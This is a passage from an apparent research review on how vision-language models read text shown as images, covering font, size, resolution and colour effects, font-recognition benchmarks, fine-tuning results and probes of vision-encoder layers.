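Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the clearest font effect in these results. It lost 6 points in Courier New, and nearly all of the loss disappears among the images it transcribed correctly. The familiarity view predicts this, since accuracy fell together with transcription. Phi-3.5 lost 5 points in Courier New even on text it transcribed correctly, which is consistent with the retention view. This is weak support, however, because Phi-3.5 was one of the least accurate models, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option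 questions.

The difference in measures that Sun and colleagues suspect, accuracy in one study and agreement in the other, can't explain a large effect. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 typed questions correctly. If it also gets 90 right as images, it must get at least 80 right in both forms, so its answers agree on at least 80 questions. If a different font cuts the image score to 50, the answers can agree on those 50 and on at most the 10 that it got wrong as typed text, or 60 in all. In general, with *T* the accuracy on typed text, *I* the accuracy on images and *A* the agreement between the two,

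*T* + *I* − 1 ≤ *A* ≤ 1 − |*T* − *I*|

A fall of 40 points in accuracy would therefore have lowered agreement by at least 20 points. The limits are looser for a model that does badly on typed text, but most of the models van Sprang and colleagues tested scored well above 60%. They also measured accuracy in each font, and the table shows that it changed little.

The choice of fonts better explains the disagreement. DejaVu Sans and Courier New are ordinary typefaces, and Sun and colleagues also found little harm from a monospaced font. The conflict is therefore between the results for Priestacy and "Cursive", a category that could include anything from neat italic script to a scrawl. The models read the "Cursive" text about as well as DejaVu Sans, so the font was evidently mild. The prompts also differ, because van Sprang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and Sun and colleagues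 generally didn't. Testing Priestacy with step-by-step prompts and recording the transcripts would show how much of the 47 points comes from the letters.

*VISTA-Bench* reports results between those of the two studies. Its preliminary tests rendered questions as images in 16-point Arial, Times New Roman, Cambria and Brush Script, which imitates brush lettering. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B each scored about the same in the first three fonts and lower in Brush Script on all four question sets. On MMLU, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 68.5% in Arial to 64.5% in Brush Script. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking scored only 3.1 points lower on the full benchmark when it read images instead of typed text. That gap was 9.2 points with Brush Script and almost zero with clean standard fonts.

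Script fonts usually have smaller lower-case letters than Arial at the same point size, so some of this loss may be due to size. Even so, across the three studies, average accuracy is nearly the same for ordinary printed fonts, but imitation handwriting can lower it substantially. This is roughly what the familiarity view predicts.

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Van Sprang and colleagues tested models on typed questions and on ten renderings of each question (three fonts at three resolutions, plus one in colour). InternVL3-14B was the most consistent model, but it gave the same answer to every version of a question only 72.1% of the time, counting only images that it had transcribed correctly. Its average accuracy was nearly the same on typed text (82.1%) and on images (82.6%). The changed answers appear to favour the retention view, but the study had no control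 such as shifting the text by a few pixels. That shift might have changed as many answers as a new font did, because a model that is nearly evenly split between two options may switch for any reason.

### Real pages and redrawn pages

Sun and colleagues report that models do better on real documents than on text rendered for an experiment, as expected if familiarity matters. On QASPER, GPT-5.2 scored 51.92% when it received the papers as typed text and 77.25% when it received page images. Sun and colleagues suggest that such pages resemble the documents in the models' training data.

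One problem with this comparison is that Sun and colleagues describe the questions inconsistently. They write that they removed questions that depend on tables or figures, but in an appendix note they label these scores as coming from questions that do. If the note is right, the images contained information that the typed version lacked.

Redrawing the pages had mixed effects. On the full set of QASPER questions, four models lost about 4 to 23 points on redrawn text when the instruction was typed. When the instruction was part of the image, three of them changed by less than a point, and InternVL3-8B scored about 8 points higher on the redrawn version. These results don't establish that familiar page design helps, though it may.

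### Letter size and resolution

Point size and resolution both determine how many pixels a letter gets. With resolution in dots per inch (DPI), the height of the type in pixels is

pixels = points × DPI / 72

At 72 DPI, 9-point type is 9 pixels high from the top of the tallest letters to the bottom of the lowest, and an "x" is only about 5 pixels high.

Sun and colleagues shrank their images of ARC questions in steps. Most models kept their accuracy down to half the original width and height, but their accuracy dropped sharply at smaller sizes. InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy hardly changed at any scale, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a component that adjusts how the model processes images of different resolutions. A compact rendering in 10-point type also led to higher accuracy than some higher-resolution renderings.

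The point-size tests in *VISTA-Bench* show a similar limit. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B did worst at 9 points and best at 32 to 48. At 64 points their accuracy levelled off or fell slightly, because larger type breaks the text into more lines. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, 9-point type raised the accuracy gap between typed text and images of text from 3.1 to 7.7 percentage points. The first two models still did worse with images than with typed text at the best sizes, so small type can't be the only cause of their gap.

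Van Sprang and colleagues compared 50, 100 and 200 DPI and counted the visual tokens each open model used. Putting those counts next to the share of images that each model transcribed perfectly suggests why some models cope better than others with low resolution:

| Model | Tokens per image, 50 DPI | Tokens per image, 200 DPI | Perfect transcripts, 50 DPI | Perfect transcripts, 200 DPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
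| InternVL3-14B | 1,683 | 1,631 | 88.9% | 88.6% |
| Phi-3.5 | 611 | 577 | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 584 | 1,668 | 85.3% | 94.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 256 | 1,051 | 73.9% | 92.9% |
| Mistral-Small | 116 | 1,011 | 73.9% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 106 | 978 | 77.8% | 96.9% |

InternVL3-14B and Phi-3.5 use about the same number of tokens at both resolutions, and their transcription accuracy barely changes. The models that use far fewer tokens for small images transcribe them much less accurately. A person can still read the coarse letters in a 50-DPI image, so many models may do poorly at that resolution more because they have too few patches per letter than because the image lacks detail.

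Lowering the resolution reduced question-answering accuracy less than it reduced the share of perfect transcripts. Mistral-Small's accuracy fell from 81.4% at 200 DPI to 74.6% at 50 DPI, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B's fell from 81.9% to 79.7%. A transcript with one wrong letter no longer counts as perfect, but such an error rarely changes what a question means. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed only 57.4% of the 50-DPI images perfectly but answered 73.4% of the questions correctly, down from 83.8% at 200 DPI.

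Some of the accuracy loss at low resolution remains even when models transcribe the text correctly. On correctly transcribed images, GPT-5-mini scored 87.5% at 200 DPI and 84.0% at 50 DPI. The two scores cover somewhat different questions, because models transcribe fewer images perfectly at 50 DPI. The images they still transcribe perfectly are probably shorter and easier, which would make the real loss larger than 3.5 points.

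Research on visual text compression provides a more exact measurement of legibility. Developers use this technique to turn long documents into page images, because a page can take up fewer tokens as an image than as text. In *FOCUSVTC*, Zhong, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well Qwen3.5-9B could transcribe 15 fonts at eight sizes, all at 72 DPI. They used random text so the model couldn't guess a blurred letter from the rest of the word. They measured the character error rate, which works like the word error rate but counts single characters.

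They set the limit at a 5% character error rate. At that rate, if errors are independent, about 23% of five-letter words contain at least one error. DejaVu Sans and Verdana were the first fonts to meet the limit, at 9 points, and interpolation between the tested sizes puts their thresholds at 8.69 and 8.68 points. In 9-point DejaVu Sans, a text of 32,000 tokens took up about 8,370 visual tokens, roughly a quarter as many.

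DejaVu Sans and Verdana have almost the same overall error rate, but the errors occur on different letters. DejaVu Sans produced fewer errors on "cl", "rn" and "i", and Verdana fewer on "j". On a set of such easily confused sequences, the error rate was 0.30 percentage points lower with DejaVu Sans (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.52). Zhong and colleagues also compared the fonts on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, where their finished system scored 56.40 with DejaVu Sans and 54.93 with Verdana. A small difference in legibility could matter on such tasks if the misread characters are in a name or number that the question asks about.

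### Enlarging only part of the page

Larger type uses more tokens across the whole document, even though a question may concern only one sentence. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-9B to read pages at 72 DPI and enlarge any region it needs. The model specifies a page and the corners of a box, and a program returns that region from a 144 DPI copy of the page. The model can do this several times before it answers.

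The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned from about 29,400 worked examples that link each step of reasoning to a place on a page. Every document was drawn at seven resolutions. In the second, the model was trained to use the enlarging tool and received a reward for each correct answer, plus a bonus if it had enlarged the right places with few wasted requests. The bonus was largest at 72 DPI and fell to zero at 144 DPI, where enlarging is unnecessary.

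| LongBench score | Qwen3.5-9B, typed text | Qwen3.5-9B, 72-DPI pages | Trained model, 72-DPI pages with enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 tasks | 55.86 | 35.86 | 56.40 |
| Finding a passage, English | 100.00 | 29.25 | 98.50 |
| Summarising news articles | 23.79 | 21.79 | 23.57 |

The untrained model lost 20 points on average when reading small type, and the trained model recovered all of them. Most of the loss was on tasks where the answer depends on the exact wording of a few passages. Summary scores fell very little, since a model can summarise an article without reading every word correctly. The trained model had extra practice as well as the tool, so the table doesn't show how much the larger letters helped by themselves.

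Zhong and colleagues mention two related methods. AGAR, by Zeng and colleagues, requires no training. It uses the model's attention to choose which stretches of text to enlarge, then runs the model again. Tang and colleagues estimate a "transport cost" to decide whether to supply text in typed or visual form, and they re-encode selected regions at higher resolution.

All of this is easiest when the original text is available, because a program can then redraw it in more detail. A photographed form has no sharper copy, but enlarging the photograph would still spread each letter over more patches. The steady transcription scores of InternVL3-14B at 50 DPI suggest that this alone could help.

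## Whether models notice the look of words they read correctly

A model that scores the same on text in Arial and Courier New may have discarded the difference between the fonts, or it may have kept it but not needed it for the questions. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by asking a model directly about the font, size or colour of the text, or by asking about the meaning of the words and checking whether the answer changes when only the lettering does.

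### Naming the font, size, style and colour

For *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues built a test called FontBench from 250 images of short texts. They used 26 fonts (20 for Latin script and the rest for Chinese, Arabic and Devanagari), eight sizes, eight colours and four styles: regular, bold, italic and bold italic. Each image came with one multiple-choice question per property. Every question had four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the 15 models had to reply with a single letter. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

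| Model | Font family | Size | Style | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8 | 52.4 | 33.6 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.0 | 44.8 | 28.0 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.8 | 39.2 | 28.8 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2 | 44.4 | 27.6 | 97.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 36.0 | 34.4 | 30.4 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.8 | 36.0 | 33.2 | 96.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | 26.0 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 24.8 |

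All but two models identified colour easily. The exceptions, Pixtral-12B and GLM-4.5V, scored about 25% on every property, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that they didn't use the image at all. When models got the font family wrong, they usually chose a font of the same type. For example, they confused Arial with Helvetica but seldom mistook a serif font for a monospaced one.

Larger models did no better overall. Averaged over the four properties, Qwen2.5-VL scored 51.2% with 7 billion parameters, 47.5% with 32 billion and 51.1% with 72 billion. Zhou and colleagues infer that the training data lacks labels for typography, which extra parameters can't replace. They also note that most models did equally well on easy and hard questions, as they would if they were guessing. They name Gemini 3 Flash as the one model that did worse on hard questions, but it scored slightly higher on them (67.1%)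 than on easy ones (65.9%). The easy and hard averages also include colour, which nearly every model got right at any difficulty, so they are weak evidence about the other properties.

The size question partly tests whether a model uses the size labels as the test defines them. Gemini 3 Flash got 88.7% of the "large" texts right and none of the "extra large" ones, because it labeled those "large" too. GPT-5.2 got 90.3% of the extra-large texts right but only 35.5% of the medium ones. When Zhou and colleagues shrank the images to a quarter of their width and height, both models' accuracy on size fell to chance. If the correct answers stayed the same, a model that judged size perfectly would have done badly as well, since 48-point letters were now as small as 12-point letters in the original images.

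Qwen3-VL-8B's answers about font style barely depended on the actual style. It answered "regular" for 69% of the regular texts, 71% of the bold ones, 80% of the italic ones and 68% of the bold-italic ones. These percentages correspond to 78 regular, 95 bold, 40 italic and 37 bold-italic images. Always answering "regular" would therefore score 31.2%, exactly what GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max scored, and always answering "bold" would score 38%, more than any model in the test.

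Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how vision encoders work. The average colour within a patch indicates the colour of the text, and the number of patches the letters cover indicates its size. Bold is harder to recognise, they argue, because it requires comparing a stroke's thickness with the normal strokes of its typeface, which current encoders don't support.

### A second test with a different result

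Benson (2026), in *FontBench*, a separate benchmark with the same name, asked models for six properties of each image at once: font family, broad category, weight, modifier (such as italic or underline), letter spacing and line height. The results that Benson lists on the benchmark's site cover 17 model configurations and 728 images. Some of them, in per cent:

| Model | Font family | Category | Weight | Modifier |
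|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.1 | 97.3 | 90.5 | 99.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 96.8 | 91.5 | 99.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.9 | 96.4 | 82.1 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12.5 | 85.0 | 75.3 | 97.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.4 | 62.1 | 71.3 | 83.7 |

GPT-6 Astra got all six properties right on 40.1% of the images, the highest share of any model. Benson calculates that this would rise to 83.2% if font family were excluded. Models that can rarely name a typeface can therefore often describe it well, and the best models rarely miss italics.

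Claude Haiku 4.5's scores of 71.3% and 83.7% may overstate its ability. Benson doesn't give the share of images in regular weight or without a modifier, so the model could have earned much of both scores by giving the most common answer. Doing so could produce a score of 99% only if nearly every image lacked a modifier.

Newer models alone probably can't explain why style was so hard in one test and so easy in the other, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is only slightly newer than the Gemini models that Zhou and colleagues tested. A fault in their images could explain the difference. They drew the texts with Pillow, a Python library that normally needs a separate font file for bold or italic letters. If their program used the regular file for some fonts, those texts would look regular even when labelled bold or italic. Their list of font families also includes "Arial Bold", which looks bold even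 in its "regular" style. This explanation is only a guess, since their published samples do show all four styles. But they report no test in which people answered the same questions, which could have revealed such a fault.

The font-family results are also hard to judge without human scores, since most people can't tell Arial from Helvetica. Zhou and colleagues compare Gemini 3 Flash's 80.8% with the ability of an untrained person, but they base the comparison on earlier literature, and Benson hasn't measured human agreement either.

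Real designs seem harder than clean test images. *A Typography Benchmark for Co-Creative Graphic-Design Agents* covers 989 design templates with 2,568 pieces of text. The best of four models identified 29.9% of the fonts. The models could locate words styled differently from the text around them, but none recovered such a span exactly.

### Font names in the wrong font

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Texture or Semantics?*, built the Font Recognition Benchmark from 15 common fonts, from Arial and Times New Roman to the script fonts Lobster and Pacifico. The easy set has 150 images, with ten sentences in each font. When 13 models had to name the font in their own words, the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 31.3% right. GPT-4o got 24.7%, or 30.7% when prompted to reason step by step, and GPT-4o-mini got none.

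These scores depend heavily on how the question is asked. With a list of the 15 fonts to choose from, GPT-4o rose to 66.7% and GPT-4o-mini to 33.3%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at about 29%. Random guessing from the list would score only 6.7%, so GPT-4o-mini must have had some information about the fonts even when it couldn't name any. The wrong answers on the easy set also contain information that the scores leave out. About 65% of them listed several candidates or gave only a broad type, such as serif, another 11% declined to name a font, and only 24% confidently gave a single wrong font.

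The hard set resembles psychologist J. Ridley Stroop's 1935 test, in which people saw colour words in ink of a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and had to name the ink colour. This takes longer than naming the colour of a plain patch, because people read the word automatically and it suggests a competing answer. Li and colleagues drew each of the 15 font names in each of the 15 fonts, for a total of 225 images. In one, the word "Arial" appears in Monoton, a decorative font made of parallel lines, and the model answers "Arial".

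When models answered in their own words, the best score on this set was 15.1%, by GPT-4o when prompted to reason step by step. Without that prompt GPT-4o got 12.4%, slightly less than the 13.3% of Llama 3.2 11B, an open model. Choosing from the list raised GPT-4o to 27.1%, but seven of the nine open models then scored exactly 6.67%. The font matches the written name in 15 of the 225 images, so a model that always answers with the name it reads would score 6.67%. A model that picked at random would also average 6.67%, but it would get exactly 15 answers right only about one time in nine, so it is very unlikely that seven models did so by chance. Li and colleagues also found that in 70% of the wrong answers on the hard set, the model had given the written name as the font.

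This shows that the written word can override whatever a model has detected about how the letters look, but not that the model has detected nothing. On websites that offer fonts, the word "Lobster" usually appears in the Lobster font, so a model trained on such pages could learn to rely on the name. Li and colleagues gave six of the models up to six pictures of single letters as examples, and accuracy on the hard set rose by less than 4 points.

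When Zhou and colleagues ran newer models on the same benchmark with the list of fonts, Gemini 3 Flash scored 56.7% on the easy set and 29.8% on the hard one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.0% and 15.6%, and every Qwen model they tried scored about 6.7% on the hard set. GPT-5.2 scored 26.7% on the easy set, 40 points below what Li and colleagues found for the older GPT-4o. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at recognising fonts, so differences in prompts or settings probably explain much of the gap.

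Both groups also examined attention maps, which show how strongly a model draws on each part of the image. Attention spread widely or fell on the background instead of concentrating on the edges of the letters. The maps come only from images that the models got wrong, so with no correct answers for comparison, they can't show that this pattern caused the errors.

### Decorative lettering and descriptions of a concept

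In *Revealing the Impact of Visual Text Style on Attribute-based Descriptions*, Wang, Larson and Zhao tested whether the style of lettering affects answers to questions unrelated to style. They drew the names of cat and dog breeds on blank backgrounds in functional and decorative lettering. The functional lettering was black and used eight sans-serif fonts, such as Arial and Verdana. The decorative lettering used eight script fonts, such as Brush Script and Edwardian Script, in black, red, blue, green or purple.

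They first asked two models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and GPT-4o-mini, to identify the breed in every image, and dropped any image either model got wrong. Qwen identified 98.5% of the functional images and 96.0% of the decorative ones, and GPT-4o-mini about 99% of both. For each of the 32 breeds they kept, they used 36 images in each kind of lettering. They then asked the models to list the breed's typical attributes as adjectives. For each image, they used five wordings of the request and repeated each five times, which gave 900 lists per breed and kind of lettering from each model.

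To compare the lists, Wang and colleagues calculated how often each term *w* occurred among all the terms in the functional lists, *P*(*w*), and in the decorative lists, *Q*(*w*). Their measure is the total variation distance:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*w*) − *Q*(*w*)|

The distance is 0 if each term is equally common in both sets and 1 if the sets share no terms. For example, it is 0.1 if "playful" makes up 30% of one set and 20% of the other, "small" makes up 20% and 30%, and everything else is the same. A tenth of the terms in one set would then have to change for it to match the other.

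The distance was above zero for every breed, and a chi-squared test gave *p* < 0.001 each time. However, the test assumes that observations are independent, and these are not. Wang and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model almost always give the same answer to the same input, so the five repetitions are nearly identical. Counting them separately makes a small difference look far more certain than it is.

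The comparison of individual fonts is better evidence. For both models, lists from two fonts of different kinds differed more on average than lists from two fonts of the same kind, so ordinary variation between fonts doesn't account for the whole shift. Colour might account for some of it, since only the decorative lettering was coloured. Testing the decorative names in black would show how much of the effect comes from the letter shapes.

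The practical effect is easiest to see in the commonest attributes. With Qwen, the three most frequent ones differed between the two kinds of lettering for 13 of the 32 breeds. In five of these, one kind of lettering brought in a physical attribute where the other had one of temperament:

| Breed | Functional lettering | Decorative lettering |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | small | loyal |
| Pug | small | playful |
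| Maine Coon | strong | gentle |
| Ragdoll | fluffy | affectionate |
| Miniature Pinscher | versatile | compact |

Wang and colleagues suggest that decorative lettering may favour temperament because both have to do with emotion, though they say this needs more work. Four breeds out of five is weak support, because a fair coin tossed five times lands on the same side at least four times in 37.5% of cases. A change in the top three attributes can also reflect a small difference. If the third and fourth are almost equally common, a few different lists are enough to swap them.

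Misreading may still affect the results, even though the models identified every breed correctly when asked for it. A model may process a word less thoroughly when asked for a list of adjectives. If a thin script makes it less certain of the word, it might fall back on attributes that suit any pet, such as "playful" or "affectionate". The results give this some support, since Qwen read the decorative names slightly less well than the functional ones and showed the larger shift, while GPT-4o-mini read both equally well and showed a smaller one. A simple check would be to ask the model to write the breed before its adjectives in the same answer.

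### Recoloured words and judgements of sentiment

In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) varied only the colour of the text. They wrote 100 short sentences that mix positive and negative words, such as one that calls a system excellent and its design terrible. They rendered each sentence in a single font, first all in black and then with either the positive or the negative words in one of six colours at three strengths. Four models labelled each sentence positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). The bias for a colour is the average score with that colour minus the average score in black.

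| Model | Largest positive shift | Largest negative shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.01 |

A shift of −0.48 could mean that 48 of the 100 sentences moved down one step, such as from neutral to negative, or that 24 moved from positive to negative. Qwen2-VL-7B shifted most towards positive when the positive words were green or blue, and most towards negative when the negative words were red. Stronger colours tended to have a larger effect in this model and in IDEFICS2. The table gives each model's most extreme result out of 36 colour conditions, so typical shifts are smaller.

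Misreading is an unlikely cause in this experiment, because even the strongest colours were dark. Against white, the strongest red has a contrast ratio of about 10 and the strongest green about 4.6. Black has a ratio of 21, and web accessibility guidelines recommend at least 4.5 for ordinary text. Less legible words would also tend to have less influence, but the largest shifts were towards the coloured words.

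Emphasis is a more serious alternative to the explanation that models associate red with bad. A single coloured word in a black sentence stands out, and writers use colour to mark what matters. A model that gives more weight to "terrible" when it is red may have learned this convention, and some human readers might also give the red word more weight when a sentence is evenly balanced. Colouring the neutral words instead would show the effect of each colour by itself.

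Ide and colleagues tested whether CLIP links colour with meaning. They drew words such as "good" and "dangerous" in different colours and measured how far the image vectors pointed from "bad" towards "good". Green raised this value and blue lowered it. Only the green result matches the behaviour of Qwen2-VL-7B, which shifted towards positive with both colours. Qwen2-VL also uses a different encoder from CLIP, so we can't tell from this measurement what happened inside that model.

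Ide and colleagues then tested 100 longer texts with all the positive words in one half and all the negative words in the other. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-Mistral-7B always followed the second half, and colour had no effect on them. LLaVA-Vicuna-7B followed the first half in 97% of cases, and the range between its largest positive and negative shifts was 0.16. They conclude that position matters more than colour in such texts. IDEFICS2 doesn't fit this conclusion well, because its range grew from 0.52 on the short sentences to 0.78 on the long ones. In the other models, colour seems to matter mainly when the words alone don't determine the answer.

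### The contrast at which reading fails

Low contrast could affect answers simply by making words unreadable. To find out when this happens, Ide and colleagues had the same four models read single words in shades of grey on white, at several font sizes. An exact answer scored 1, a partial match 0.5 and anything else 0. Accuracy jumped from low to high within a narrow range of contrast, so a slight change of grey can affect whether a model reads a word. This range differed between models and between font sizes.

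In a second test, the models answered 100 questions about short passages shown in images. Ide and colleagues printed one misleading word in black and everything else in grey, then counted how often the answer contained that word. They chose the word in the passage that CLIP rated closest in meaning to the right answer. The table gives grey levels on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the contrast ratios are calculated from those levels.

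| Grey level | Contrast ratio | IDEFICS2-8B | LLaVA-Mistral-7B | LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 24% | 27% | 19% | 4% |
| 16 | 19.0 | 23% | 25% | 19% | 4% |
| 64 | 10.4 | 24% | 26% | 20% | 4% |
| 128 | 3.9 | 27% | 24% | 20% | 4% |
| 192 | 1.8 | 32% | 24% | 22% | 5% |
| 240 | 1.1 | 36% | 27% | 25% | 6% |

At grey level 1 the rest of the text is practically black, so the misleading word doesn't stand out. IDEFICS2 still included it in 24% of its answers, so the contrast can explain only the rise from 24% to 36%. The other models' rates changed by 6 points or less.

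Three of the models also did very badly on this task, averaging about 0.05 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with the correct answer, while Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 0.745. This casts doubt on the LLaVA models' apparent resistance to colour, because recolouring some of the text is unlikely to affect a model that makes little use of the text.

### Being swayed by a look the model cannot name

It is tempting to combine the two kinds of study and conclude that models respond to lettering they can't identify. Three models took part in both the Font Recognition Benchmark and one of the studies of indirect effects, which allows a rough comparison:

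| Model | Font named correctly, own words | Font chosen correctly from 15 | Effect of the look on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 33.3% | Different attributes for decorative lettering |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.0% | 7.3% | Sentiment shifts of up to 0.48 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | 8.0% | 9.3% | Sentiment shifts of up to 0.36 |

All three models were poor at naming fonts, and the look of the text affected all three models' answers. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the two columns concern different properties. The answers of Qwen2-VL-7B and IDEFICS2 shifted with colour, which most VLMs name almost perfectly. GPT-4o-mini only had to distinguish script from sans-serif lettering to give different attributes, which is much easier than telling Pacifico from Lobster. It may well be able to name that difference if asked.

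A proper test would ask one model to transcribe the word in each image, say whether the lettering is script or plain, and describe the concept the word names. If the descriptions still shifted with the lettering in images where the model read the word correctly but misidentified the lettering, the model would be responding to something it could not report. This is possible because lettering could influence a model's choice of adjectives even if the model had never learned what that lettering is called.

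Existing results rule out the strongest form of the normalisation view, since most models can name the colour of text and tell serif from monospaced type. It is less certain that the look of text affects their other answers. Colour clearly does in two small models on evenly balanced sentences, and lettering plausibly has a small effect on descriptions of pets.

### What fine-tuning proves

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a specific task. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen models on 3,000 questions of the same kind as their test, with new texts and images. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves an original weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

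*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) *BA*

Here *B* has *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows, and *α* sets the strength of the change. Only *B* and *A* change in training, which came to 0.2 to 0.3% of the parameters. Accuracy before and after, in per cent:

| Model | Font family | Size | Style | Font Recognition Benchmark, easy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2 → 46.0 | 44.4 → 66.4 | 27.6 → 27.6 | 7.3 → 14.0 |
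| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.8 → 52.8 | 39.2 → 60.0 | 28.8 → 30.4 | 14.0 → 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 36.0 → 43.6 | 34.4 → 34.4 | 30.4 → 31.2 | 8.7 → 23.3 |

The two smaller models improved by more than 20 points on size and overtook Gemini 3 Flash. The largest did not improve on size, possibly because Zhou and colleagues had to store its weights at lower precision to fit it on one processor. On the hard set of the Font Recognition Benchmark, all three stayed at 6.7%, so training on ordinary text did nothing to stop them from answering with the written name.

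Zhou and colleagues conclude that the encoder already computed font family and size, and that training only taught the models to report them. A gain after fine-tuning doesn't prove this by itself, because training can also change what an encoder computes. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification*, Chen, Lowe and Zinn (2026) trained DINOv2, a vision encoder that learned from images without captions, to distinguish 394 variants of Google's fonts. With the encoder unchanged, a probe on its summary vector for the whole image identified the variant with 36.6% accuracy. Guessing would give 0.25%, so the vector contained information about the font. When they also trained LoRA matrices inside the encoder, accuracy rose to 98.7%. Most of the final accuracy came from changes to the encoder's processing, although the information may already have been present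 in its patch vectors or earlier layers.

Zhou and colleagues list the matrices they adapted in the Qwen models as q_proj, k_proj, v_proj and o_proj. In Qwen's published code, those names belong to the language model, while the vision encoder combines the first three into one matrix called qkv. If Zhou and colleagues used the standard code, training didn't change the encoder, so it sent the language model the same vectors before and after. The information about font family and size must then have been in those vectors already, as the words and numbers were when Sun and colleagues retrained models on images of arithmetic problems.

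Even so, "reporting what it already sees" is too strong, because training may have taught the language model to use a property that the encoder's vectors already contained but that it had never extracted. For size, it may have learned only where "large" ends and "extra large" begins. Training on a few dozen examples would help to separate these possibilities, since learning four labels should take far fewer examples than learning to measure letters.

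The lack of progress on style is weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues take it as a sign that patch-based encoders can't compare stroke thickness with a norm and may need a new design. But DINOv2 is also patch-based, and after training, Chen and colleagues' model made few errors even between variants that differ only in weight, such as Roboto 300 and Roboto 400, of which there were many among the 394 they used. The best models in Benson's test also recognised weight about 90% of the time. Faults in some of the bold and italic images could also explain the lack of progress, since training on more of them would not have helped.

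## How the vision encoder gets from letter shapes to meaning

The vision encoder's output contains the words of a text and at least some information about their appearance. The two are completely mixed in the pixels. Researchers have examined the encoder's vectors at each layer to study how it gets from letter shapes to words and their meaning.

### Probing one layer at a time

To probe a layer, researchers pass images through an encoder, save the vectors the layer produces, and train a small classifier to predict a property from them, such as whether the word in the image contains the letter "r". The encoder's weights stay fixed. If the classifier does well on new words, the property can be recovered from that layer. Repeating this at every layer shows where the property becomes easy to recover, but not whether the encoder uses it.

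Karki and colleagues probed three encoders of about a billion parameters each, trained on the same data. One was a CLIP model. The other two, DINO and MAE (masked autoencoder), learned from images without captions. DINO learns to produce matching outputs for different views of one image, and MAE learns to reconstruct hidden patches of an image.

Raw accuracy is hard to compare between tasks, because a probe with two options gets half its answers right by guessing. The study therefore uses a score called percentage accuracy gain, which divides the accuracy above chance by the most that could be gained:

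gain = (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

With four options, chance is 25%, so an accuracy of 70% gives 45/75, or 0.6. With two options, the same accuracy gives 20/50, or 0.4, because chance is 50%.

The probes covered three levels of language:

- spelling: whether a word contains a given letter (26 separate probes), and which of four length ranges it falls into
- grammar: whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb
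- meaning: which of ten categories a word belongs to, such as fruit or furniture, and whether it is abstract or concrete

A probe can judge a word's length from the width of the writing, without any information about letters. Karki and colleagues controlled for this by replacing each word with a blank rectangle in the same position, with the same height and colour and a width proportional to the number of letters. They subtracted the probe's score on rectangles from its score on words, so a probe that scored 0.8 on words and 0.5 on rectangles, for example, would have an adjusted score of 0.3. They made the same correction for abstract and concrete words, since abstract words tend to be longer.

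In CLIP, information about spelling appeared in the early layers, grammar peaked in the middle layers, and meaning became clear only about 90% of the way through, around layer 29 in a 32-layer encoder. DINO and MAE also did well on spelling, but scored much lower on grammar and close to zero on meaning.

Spelling may explain some of the scores on grammar and meaning. Many English adverbs end in "-ly", and many abstract nouns end in "-ness" or "-ity", so a probe could sort such words by their endings. The scores on the ten categories are harder to explain this way, because the spellings of "plum" and "chair" give little sign that one is a fruit and the other is furniture.

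### Linking written words to pictures

A stricter test is whether the encoder represents a written word the same way as a picture of the thing it names. Karki and colleagues trained a probe to sort photographs into 143 categories and tested it on images of the written category names. They also trained a probe on the names and tested it on the photographs, then averaged the two results. A probe can succeed only if the vectors for a photograph of a horse and for the word "horse" have something in common.

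In CLIP, the score for recognising photographs began to rise steeply about 40% of the way through the network, and the score for recognising words at about 60%. Transfer between the two began to increase noticeably only after 90%. DINO and MAE scored high on both tasks by 60–70%, but transfer stayed near chance at every layer, so an encoder can recognise both a horse and the word "horse" without connecting them. The same pattern appeared with the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

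Look-alike words provide another check. For 90 of the categories, Karki and colleagues chose an unrelated word that differs by one letter, such as "house" for "horse" or "noose" for "goose". They compared how close each photograph lay to the two words:

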